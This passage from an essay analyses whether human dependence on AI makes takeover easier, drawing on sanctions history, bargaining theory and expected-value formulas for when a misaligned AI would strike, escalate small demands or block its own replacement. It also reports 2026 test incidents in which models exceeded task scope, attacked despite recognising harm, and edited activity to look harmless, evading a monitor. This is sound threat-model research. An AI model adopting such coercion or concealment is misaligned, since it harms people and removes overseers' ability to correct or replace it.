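Finally, a strike can hurt the AI. It would reveal that the AI was misaligned, and people who had been reluctant to switch it off would have much less reason to keep it once it stopped providing the service. An AI that withheld only some services would remain more useful to them. It could, for instance, keep serving everyone except the ministry responsible for AI regulation. Human suppliers can already be this selective. In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing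 Microsoft review*).

### Whether AI systems could strike

Striking gives human workers leverage because their employer cannot copy them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within days. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AI systems equally important to a company would have much less leverage, because the company could restore them from backups. To succeed, an AI strike would need the restored copies to join or humans to help.

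Whether restored copies would join a stoppage depends on why the originals stopped working. If an AI stopped because of something that happened while it was running, a copy saved before then would probably work as normal. If it stopped because of a tendency it acquired in training, every copy would share that tendency, and the company would need an older model or a different one. Switching could still take days rather than months. To cause a long stoppage, an AI would probably also have to damage data or equipment, which takes more skill than refusing to work and gives people more chances to catch it.

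Bayesian Investor also doubts that current systems could organise a strike, because they have little ability to make their goals last and no reliable way to message many other copies. One experiment suggests that they can at least produce the language of a labour dispute. According to Best AI Tools' *AI chatbots turn to Marxist theories when forced into harsh working conditions*, the political economist Andrew Hall and his colleagues Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen gave AI agents endless documents to summarise and threatened to shut them down and replace them if they made mistakes. The agents complained of unfair treatment, and some called for collective bargaining and left messages for one another in shared files. Models learn from a great deal of human writing about bad jobs, so this may be imitation. Complaints are also weak evidence that agents would stop work, let alone hold out until somebody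 gave in.

### How often economic sanctions work

Governments have long tried to change one another's behaviour by withholding trade, loans and aid. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the largest body of evidence on whether this works. It covers 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, some counted more than once because the goals or targets differed.

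| Goal | Attempts | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Change of government or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening an opponent's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change, such as giving up territory | 33 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

Some of these cases were successful only in a loose sense. An episode counted as a success even if the sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the government imposing them partly achieved.

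Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, had criticized an earlier edition of the study, which covered 115 cases and claimed 40 successes. He accepted only five. He argued that military force or a foreign-backed coup decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target made no meaningful concession in eight, that six were commercial disputes or otherwise did not belong in the study, and that three were impossible to judge. Three of the five remaining successes concerned matters he considered trivial, such as where Canada would put its embassy in Israel.

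Later researchers have been less pessimistic than Pape. According to Bapat and colleagues, newer work has convinced many scholars that sanctions can succeed under identifiable conditions. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the usual estimate of the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20% for most targeted ones. But Pape's stricter count is more relevant here because he asked what economic pressure can achieve without force, and an AI that also controlled weapons would not be relying on withheld services alone.

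All these figures may understate how effective threats are. A government that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so the governments that end up under sanctions are disproportionately stubborn. Hufbauer and colleagues include some threats in their data, but they may never have learned of private threats that worked at once.

### Why targets held out

Costlier sanctions have not reliably made governments give in. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income when they succeeded and 1.6% when they failed, excluding Iraq's extreme losses. After reclassifying the cases, Pape found no statistically significant relationship between cost and success. Iraq lost 48% of its national income for more than five years without giving in. The $10 billion a day in the example above would be about 12% of US output, a slightly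 smaller share than Rhodesia lost under British and UN sanctions from 1965. Pape attributes the end of white rule in Rhodesia to guerrilla war.

He gives several reasons for this endurance. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners. Rulers can shift the hardship onto groups with less power, as Rhodesia's white government did to the black population. Modern states are also good at finding substitutes. Britain depended more on imported food in each successive major war from Napoleon's time to the Second World War, yet blockades never starved it into surrender, because its ability to cope with shortages grew faster than its dependence.

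The example of Britain counts against the idea that dependence alone makes people yield, as do Hufbauer and colleagues' trade figures. The country imposing sanctions accounted for 33% of the target's trade in successful cases and 29% in failures, a small difference. However, few of these targets came close to relying on a single supplier for everything.

Lesotho and Nepal both made concessions after a larger neighbour restricted their trade, though both are still independent. South Africa completely surrounds Lesotho, and when it cut off trade in 1983, Lesotho's government conceded. South Africa cut off trade again in 1986, and the government fell. But South Africa was also sending commandos across the border and arming rebels, so Pape does not count this as a clear success for sanctions. India partly closed its border with Nepal in 1989 because Nepal had bought anti-aircraft guns from China.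 Thirteen months later, Nepal's king handed power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence. Of the cases Pape accepts as successes for sanctions, this is the most substantial, though he thinks Nepal's own democracy movement mattered more.

Delay usually helps the target of sanctions. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones 8.4 years. Hufbauer and colleagues think this is partly because a long episode lets a government find new suppliers and allies, and they advise imposing sanctions at full strength from the start. An AI that ran a country's power or payments could do far more damage in the first week of a shutdown than sanctions usually do in a year. If people could not find a substitute in that time, the historical success rates would understate what the AI could gain.

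### Russia's gas cuts

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, let its storage sites in Europe run low that autumn. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland, Bulgaria, Finland and several companies elsewhere when they refused. It then reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, and stopped it entirely at the end of August. Russian officials blamed technical faults and Western sanctions, but most European governments regarded the cuts as blackmail.

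Russia had some success with its smaller demand, payment in roubles. Several large buyers, including Italy's Eni, opened rouble accounts and kept receiving gas. But European governments did not give up their sanctions or their support for Ukraine, even though gas prices in August 2022 rose to more than ten times their usual level.

European countries could hold out because they found substitutes quickly enough. They bought liquefied gas from the United States and other countries, burned more coal and cut gas use by nearly a fifth over the winter. Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas when the war began, but opened one within ten months of deciding to build it. Stored gas and mild weather got the continent through in the meantime. By 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15%, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

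Refusal was expensive, and governments committed hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and firms. They could refuse because German boilers can burn gas from Texas as well as gas from Siberia. But a country whose hospitals had relied on one AI for twenty years might find no replacement on the world market. It would then have to rebuild the knowledge on its own, and its stocks would have to last until it had done so.

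### When companies withdraw digital services

Digital services can stop much faster than gas. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide. The Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's role is disputed. The company acknowledges being in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection", but denies ever suspending services to the court itself. Losing one account was a small problem because another provider offered a similar service.

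The United States increased the pressure on the court on 9 October 2026 by imposing sanctions on the ICC as an institution. Quell (2026), in *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, reports that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies, and give American businesses six months to end their ties with it. IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes the delay as a chance for a diplomatic settlement. The delay also gives the court time to find other suppliers, and an AI using this kind of coercion would have no reason to allow that time.

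New suppliers may be hard to find, though. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. An AI might similarly frighten companies that offered to replace it, in which case rival systems would be of little use.

Cutting off technology can also hurt the country that does it. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, relays a Dutch newspaper's report that on the day of the sanctions, the US Treasury licensed American firms to keep supplying and maintaining the court's software. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic and security interests. American cloud companies have reason to fear losing European customers. Fortune reports that before these sanctions, Microsoft had promised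 to fight any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

So far the court has not given in, but it is too early to say whether the pressure will work. *‘History will judge’: ICC defies sweeping US sanctions as allies rally* (Edelson, 2026) reports that eight American allies objected and that European governments were considering ways to protect the court. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the court's 125 member states met at the end of November to discuss how to delay or soften the measures, which are due to take effect on 7 April 2027.

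Microsoft also had a shorter dispute with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned Nayara, which is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. A few days later, Microsoft cut off its services, which restricted Nayara's access to its own data. Nayara sued in Delhi and turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). WorldECR (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, two days after the court issued a notice.

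Nayara said afterwards that its business had continued without disruption, according to *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), published on the news site of Rediff, the company that had stepped in. It did have to cut back operations at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Losing email and documents for about a week did less harm than losing ships. The result might have been different if Microsoft's software had been running the refinery.

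Microsoft was responding to sanctions in both disputes and was not seeking anything for itself. It also had assets, customers and a reputation to protect, so a judge in Delhi could pressure it. A misaligned AI would have no reason to obey a court order unless somebody could enforce it, and that would depend on whether people could switch the AI off and manage without it.

### Temporary concessions or lasting control

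People who give in to an AI because replacing it would take 200 days have a strong reason to shorten that time. If every two days of training and rebuilding shortened it by one day, then after 300 days of work the replacement would take only 50 days, and people could refuse the next $500 billion demand. The AI's power is therefore only temporary if the concession leaves people free to prepare.

To make its power last, the AI would have to stop people from preparing to do without it. It could demand that they stop training human operators, shut down rival systems, or hand over control of the robots that guard its data centres. Openly demanding these things would amount to asking people to surrender, and they would have good reason to refuse almost however much harm the loss of its services caused. Governments have usually refused to give in to sanctions meant to remove them from power.

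A series of small demands might work better than a single large one. The AI could first ask for a longer contract, then for access to another ministry's records, and later for fewer inspections. Granting each demand would do less harm than a stoppage, and could make the AI harder to replace. In Hufbauer and colleagues' sanctions data, modest demands succeeded about 51% of the time. If five demands each had that chance independently, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. But each concession that made the AI slower to replace would improve its chances with the next demand, while people who saw the pattern might start to resist.

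The AI might do better still by never threatening anyone. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Officials who know that replacing the AI would take 200 days may drop an inspection or a plan to hire human staff without being asked. Pape suggests studying whether landlocked countries adjust their policies in advance to suit the neighbours they depend on, which would be a useful comparison. This influence could last as long as the dependence did and would require very little capability from the AI.

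Withholding services would still fall short of takeover, since people could end the coercion by accepting the losses and rebuilding. A weak AI would therefore probably win only temporary concessions, unless it could turn them into something people cannot take back, such as command of an army or copies of itself beyond their reach. But if replacing the AI took longer than people could survive without it, even an AI with no weapons could keep control for as long as it prevented them from learning to do its work.

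## Whether an easier takeover would be attempted sooner

Whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on its chance of success (*P*), what it wants, what it can get by cooperating, and what people would do to it if it failed. So it might not want to take over even if it could, or it might try despite poor odds. Dependence on AI can change all four factors.

### What an AI needs before it would try

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith counts an AI as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help it take over. He assumes the AI chooses rationally and judges its chances fairly well. To seek takeover, the AI would have to be able to plan, have goals of the right kind, and expect more from takeover than from its other options.

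To plan in this sense, the AI has to compare courses of action by their consequences, act on the one it prefers and stick to it. People often fail to stick to their plans, such as when they resolve to go to the gym. The AI also has to consider takeover as one of its possible plans. A person sent out for coffee doesn't think of conquering the world to make sure they get it, and would immediately reject the idea if they did.

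To have a reason to take over, an AI must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that plan and care about results, because such systems are useful for tasks like running a company. He finds the case for long time horizons weaker, because an AI trained to make money over the next year may not care about anything after that.

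Dependence on AI could make takeover worth attempting for AIs with shorter-term goals. If an AI had to build its own factories and weapons, takeover might take a decade, and only an AI that cared about the distant future would attempt it. An AI that already directed an army's robots might need only a few weeks.

For an AI that can plan and has such goals, Carlsmith divides the incentives to attempt takeover into five factors: how satisfied it would be with its best option short of takeover, how much it values the world it would end up controlling, how strongly it objects to what takeover would require (such as lying or killing), how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes the prospect of failing.

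### The odds an AI would need

These factors fit a simple formula. Let *b* be the value the AI places on cooperating, *f* the value of trying and failing, and *w* the value of winning, after subtracting anything it objects to doing on the way. An attempt is worth *P* × *w* + (1 − *P*) × *f* on average, which is more than cooperating is worth when

*P* > (*b* − *f*) ÷ (*w* − *f*).

The values in this table are invented.

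| Situation | Cooperating | Failing | Winning | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 0 | 100 | above 60% |
| People give the AI more of what it wants | 90 | 0 | 100 | above 90% |
| People keep the AI running even after a failed attempt | 60 | 50 | 100 | above 20% |
| Both changes | 90 | 50 | 100 | above 80% |
| The AI expects people to retrain it soon | 10 | 0 | 100 | above 10% |

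In the starting case, an AI with a 51% chance of success would be just above the takeover threshold but would not attempt a takeover. An AI that expected retraining would attempt one with an 11% chance of success, far below the threshold.

Dependence therefore gives an AI more reason to attempt a takeover and also more reason to cooperate. Suppose it raises the AI's chance of success from 30% to 70%. If cooperating is still worth 60, the AI now has reason to attempt a takeover. But if dependence has also raised the value of cooperating to 90, because people now give the AI more computing power and more freedom to pursue its goals, the AI still does better by cooperating.

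How much an AI gains from cooperating depends on what it wants. An AI that wants to do its job well benefits from a society that gives it more work, but one that wants as many paperclips as possible might gain little from even a generous share of the world's steel compared with all the matter it could use after a takeover.

The third row of the table may be the most worrying. If people still needed an AI even after it had tried to take over, it would have much less to lose by failing, so an attempt could be worthwhile for it even if success was unlikely.

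Most of this mattered little in classic arguments about superintelligence, because they assumed that takeover would almost certainly succeed. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. If leaving the world alone were worth 99.9 to this AI, winning 100 and losing 0, it would need a better than 99.9% chance of success to prefer takeover. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% risk of losing its only paperclip would make the plan less appealing.

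He also argues that people can restrain an AI more easily when it has few routes to power. If it can win only by lying, training it to avoid lying might be enough to restrain it, but an AI with many routes can look for one it doesn't object to. A society that depends on AI gives a fairly weak AI better odds and more routes, which brings it closer to the position that only a superintelligence holds in the classic arguments.

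### Would trade be better than seizure?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who is less worried than most about AI takeover, explains why in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He argues that an AI whose values differ from ours, such as one that wants paperclips, could seek the legal right to its own labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Fighting would use up resources and might end with people shutting it down, and other AI systems that stood to lose would also resist. Barnett thinks any future war of conquest would more likely be between alliances that each include humans and AIs. He adds that his own values differ from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

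Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, notes that this argument fits within Carlsmith's framework as a claim about how good the AI's peaceful option is. In the formula, Barnett thinks *b* is high and *f* is low, while Carlsmith leaves both values open.

Erich Grunewald replies that the same considerations should have protected the Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for modern humans too, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and no single human was in charge. The Neanderthals still died out, largely because of modern humans. Barnett accepts that one population sometimes eliminates another, but denies that intelligent groups with different values generally do so. Neanderthals also shared no courts or contracts with modern humans, so their extinction is weak evidence about the legal order Barnett has in mind.

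Dependence is a bigger problem for his argument. Trade is better than seizure when the other side has something to sell and can defend what it owns. If AI did nearly all the work and staffed the police, people would have little to offer and no way to enforce a contract. AI systems might still uphold property rights to protect themselves from one another, but they could do that without giving people the same rights.

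AIs might lawfully outcompete people and end up with almost all the wealth, and Barnett doesn't regard such a peaceful takeover as very bad in itself. Cotton-Barratt is less comfortable with it, because AI systems that had gained power legally might decide that people used too many resources, reduce their rights and then their numbers, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. If people could not regain control, this would be an AI takeover even though no AI had attacked anyone.

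### When bargaining fails

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks when AI systems with broadly human abilities would fight people. He uses the bargaining theory of war, which holds that fighting destroys things both sides want, so there should be a deal that both prefer to war.

Suppose that people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, that the winner of a war takes everything, and that fighting costs each side 10. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning, war is worth 20 to it and 60 to people, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40. If people's dependence on the AI raises its chance to 70%, the AI will accept nothing below 60, and people should be willing to give it up to 80. The two sides can still avoid war, but people lose most of what they had.

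Goldstein thinks two causes of war are especially likely between AI and humanity. One is poor information, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works. In the example, people who still believed the AI had a 30% chance of winning would offer no more than 40, while an AI that knew its chance was 70% would refuse anything under 60. A society that has never tested whether it can manage without AI could easily underestimate the AI's chance in this way.

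The other is that neither side may be able to make a binding promise. If people expect the AI's chance of winning to rise from 30% to 70%, they can expect to keep at most 40 later, while fighting now is worth 60 to them. The AI could promise not to use its future strength, but people would have no reason to believe it. Goldstein is concerned with sudden jumps in AI capability, but growing dependence would also shift power toward the AI, even if its capability didn't change. People could at least slow that shift without fighting, by training staff and keeping manual controls.

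In a wider project he calls cultural alignment, Goldstein looks for institutions that would make peace attractive to AI systems, as an alternative to giving them particular goals. One of his proposals is to let them take part in democracy, as citizens of existing countries or of their own democratic state.

The proposal could raise the value of cooperating, but it could also give AI a great deal of power. If every copy of an AI had a vote, whoever owned the most servers could win elections. A state run by AI would also give AIs a place to run servers without human interference, which the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario have to acquire secretly. The model treats humanity and AI as two unified sides, an assumption Barnett doubts. If only control of nearly everything would satisfy an AI, no deal that left people with much would prevent a war.

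### Waiting or acting early

A patient AI has a good reason to wait while dependence grows, because its chance of success rises as people hand more over to AI and lose more of their skills. Suppose an AI values winning at 100, cooperating indefinitely at 20 and failing at 0. It has a 40% chance of success today and would have a 70% chance in two years. Attacking now is worth 40 on average, while attacking later is worth 70 if the AI still exists and has the same goals by then. If it thinks the chance of that is below about 57% (40 ÷ 70), it does better to attack now, ignoring anything it would gain by cooperating in the meantime.

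Models may be replaced in less than two years. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July 2026 exercise, and by September Anthropic was already testing its successor, Mythos 5.1. An AI that expected its developers to retrain or retire it within months might decide that it had little to lose by acting early. But it might not mind being replaced if it expected the next model to share its goals, or if it cared only about its current task.

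*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) tested whether models would sabotage research, including in scenarios where they faced replacement, and found no confirmed cases. None of the models could reliably tell the tests from real use, so their good behavior was probably not just a result of knowing they were being tested. Still, sabotaging research is a much smaller step than attempting a takeover, and a model might also have held back because it expected sabotage to fail.

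Rival AIs could also prompt an early attempt. In the example, if another AI had a 50% chance of taking over first, waiting would be worth 35 instead of 70. An AI might also attack early because it expected people to notice their weakening position and shut it down. A war or disaster, the kind of shock Christiano expects to trigger a collapse, could raise the AI's odds of success for a few weeks and give it a reason not to wait any longer.

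An easier takeover would not necessarily come sooner. Fear of retraining or of rivals would push an AI to act while people could still defeat it, and a failed attempt would warn them. But an AI that felt secure could let dependence on AI grow until it was almost sure to win.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

AI systems far below the takeover threshold have already taken harmful actions that nobody authorised. In the July exercise, agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. Faulty instructions sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but an agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed.

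Mythos 5 often described the people it targeted as simulated. To test how much this belief mattered, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the test. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the notes also told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected an alignment test.

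Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

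The models broke rules to finish tasks that people had given them, and there is no sign that they did so to help AI gain control. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. One model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) interprets an OpenAI incident from the same month in the same way. An AI that was planning a takeover would also have had good reason to avoid drawing attention to itself over a test.

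The incidents do show that current models at least partly meet some of Carlsmith's conditions. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models worked towards their objective for 10 to 34 hours. Their inhibitions were also weak, and they often went ahead with an action after recognising that it might harm someone. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its four cases. None of the incidents involved a goal that extended beyond the task and would make lasting power worth having.

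Mythos 5's reasoning also raises a problem for the attempt condition, which depends on an AI judging its situation fairly accurately. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Its written reasoning was persuasive enough that one of the company's new monitoring systems would have missed the incident. An AI with a similar bias might overestimate its chances and attempt a takeover when its odds were poor.

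Less capable models are not reliably better behaved. In a separate analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It thinks training methods strongly influence the rate. If dependence made weaker models capable of a takeover, people could not count on those models being less willing to break rules than stronger ones.

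## Arguments that dependence does not make takeover easier

A critic could deny that AI needs less capability to take over as people hand more work to it. Or they could accept this but argue that it hardly matters, because a superintelligence would succeed in taking over anyway or because people would by then have little left to lose.

### Superintelligence could come first

An AI that could defeat any society would gain little from people's dependence on it. In its 2025 essay *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, imagines an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week. Waiting for experiments would slow such an AI down, but MIRI still expects it to win as decisively as a modern army would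 against a medieval one.

Such an AI might also arrive before people depend on weaker ones. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then estimates how long other changes would take from that point.

| Change | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
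| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

By Alexander's median estimates, AI surpasses the best human minds six years before it does even half of office work. But the AI in the third row, which is closer to what MIRI has in mind, arrives at about the same time as widespread use. Alexander also guesses that people will lose the ability to stop AI either when superhuman AI is in wide use or when a much stronger superintelligence has a smaller foothold. He admits this is hand-waving, but he assumes that AI needs less capability to become unstoppable when people use it more widely.

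When MIRI posted *The Problem* on an online forum, readers argued about whether AI would stay at roughly human level for years before far surpassing people. According to the essay, once AI can do something at all, it very soon vastly outstrips people. Greenblatt objected that this was not true of chess, Go, essay writing or computer code. A defender of the essay admitted that the passage exaggerated. He noted that chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become seriously superhuman, and that Go programs took about eight years from 2009. He still thought that people can usually keep up for only a handful of years once machines become competitive at a professional task.

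Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that AI with broadly human abilities will exist for about 18 months before AI that is much harder to stop. He thinks a three-year period would make takeover about a third as likely, because people could study misbehaving systems while they were too weak to win and use well-behaved ones for safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replies with the example of a city raising dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, the city has to learn to control them while they are small, and its methods may fail on the first dragon able to burn it down.

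Shlegeris's optimism relies on AI showing its bad tendencies well before it can take over. Dependence would shorten the time between the two by making AI dangerous at lower capability. He makes part of this point when he calls it foolish to assume that AI systems that behaved well with little power will still behave well once people have given them more.

If AI stays at roughly human level for only 18 months, the objection is mostly right. An army could give an AI control of its drones in that time, but few engineers would retire and take their knowledge with them, so people would keep most of their ability to resist. Over several decades, both the handover and the loss of knowledge could happen. One participant who leans towards MIRI's view could imagine 10 to 50 years of gradual progress, but thought it more likely than not that by the end AI systems would be running everything and slowly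 displacing people.

MIRI expects superintelligence to win, but it still thinks dependence matters. *The Problem* warns that AI services will become more costly to shut down as the economy comes to rely on them, which would make it harder for governments to halt development in time.

### Other AI systems could defend people

In a society that runs on AI, an attacker would also have to get past AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in a podcast interview, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down into separate premises. LeCun expects people to have personal AI assistants that are at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. By the same reasoning, each bank, ministry or army that adopts AI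 adds another system an attacker would have to get past. These systems would have different makers and tasks, and most would have no reason to help a rogue AI overthrow their owners.

A commenter on *The Problem* argued more broadly that markets and bureaucracies shape events more than any single agent does. Butchers and bakers provide people's dinner out of self-interest, so an economy of competing AI firms might also serve people even if none of the AI systems cared about them. Another participant replied that many of these systems might be copies of a few misaligned models, which would have much more in common than rival butchers do.

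Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different developers had built them.

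*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods may explain this.

Correlated errors make a large group of models less useful than it looks. If *n* models are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

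*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that were estimating quantities. Thirty such models are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. Unlike Kim and colleagues, this paper found no clear sign that models of the same family were more alike than others.

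Guards with a shared weakness would have the same problem. Suppose five AI systems from different makers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1 attack in 100,000 gets past all five. But if half of each system's misses come from a flaw that all five share, about 1 in 20 gets through. Kim and colleagues found something like this when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

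However, these studies measured models' mistakes rather than their goals. Two models can overestimate the same quantity without both seeking power, and a model guarding against attacks can miss one without taking part in it. Misbehaviour also seems to vary more between models than wrong answers do, since Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July exercise.

The objection is therefore strong when the attacker is a single AI of modest ability, which might find a society with many other AI systems harder to overpower than one with few. It is weaker when an attack exploits a flaw that the AI guards share, because people in a dependent society may be unable to do the guards' work when they fail. Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's views with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, and find that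 the two disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects attackers and defenders to keep countering each other for a long time. People can keep this up only if they can recover from each successful attack, and dependence makes recovery harder.

### Industrial societies have survived attacks on their machines

People have depended on machines for more than a century without becoming easy to conquer. A modern city without electricity soon loses its water pumps, lifts and refrigerators. Yet bombing factories and power stations has seldom defeated societies quickly, as it should have if this dependence made them weak.

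Countries have kept fighting after heavy attacks on their industry and power supply. German weapons production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, while Allied bombing grew heavier. In 1991 the US-led coalition disabled nearly 90% of Iraq's generating capacity, yet Iraq left Kuwait only after a ground offensive. In May 1999 NATO blacked out most of Serbia by dropping graphite filaments on its power equipment. Engineers restored much of the supply within a day or so, and the government held out for another month. By the summer of 2024 Russia had destroyed, damaged or captured more than two thirds of Ukraine's pre-war generating capacity, and Ukraine was still fighting. Pape, who found few cases of sanctions succeeding, also concluded in a 1996 book on air power that bombing civilians rarely makes a government give in.

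Cyberattacks on Ukraine since 2022 have done less damage than missiles. On the day of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army also used. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped malware that would have cut power at high-voltage substations. In December 2023, hackers cut off about 24 million customers of Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which took about a week to restore its services. A month later, another attack left some 600 apartment buildings in Lviv without heating for about two days in freezing weather.

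None of these attacks changed the course of the war much. Digital technology also helped Ukraine hold out, because the government could copy essential records to data centres abroad and use Starlink satellite terminals when other connections failed.

Attackers have done better when they found something the whole war effort depended on. In May 1944 Allied bombers began a sustained attack on the plants that made Germany's synthetic fuel. The plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September, which grounded much of the German air force. American analysts concluded after the war that the power system had been vulnerable too, but Allied planners had never made it a main target. Germany had been vulnerable all along, but the Allies took years to find out where, and then needed thousands of bombers to exploit the weakness.

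In all these wars, the people who ran and repaired the machines were on the defenders' side. Ukraine's neighbours also sent it transformers and electricity. A misaligned AI that ran a power grid would already control the equipment, and in a deeply dependent society it might control the repair robots too.

Occupied France is a closer comparison in this respect. France was one of the world's leading industrial countries when it fell to Germany in six weeks in 1940. The occupiers then took about a third of its output, largely by keeping French officials, railways and factories working. Some miners went on strike and some railway workers sabotaged trains, which machines under an AI's control would not do.

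This history shows that dependence on machines does not always weaken a society. Industry made countries stronger because their own people operated it, and AI that stayed loyal might also make them stronger, including against a rogue AI that had no access to their systems. But the history gives little reason to think a country would be safe from an AI that its people already rely on to run and repair the machines.

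### Adoption could be slow enough for institutions to adapt

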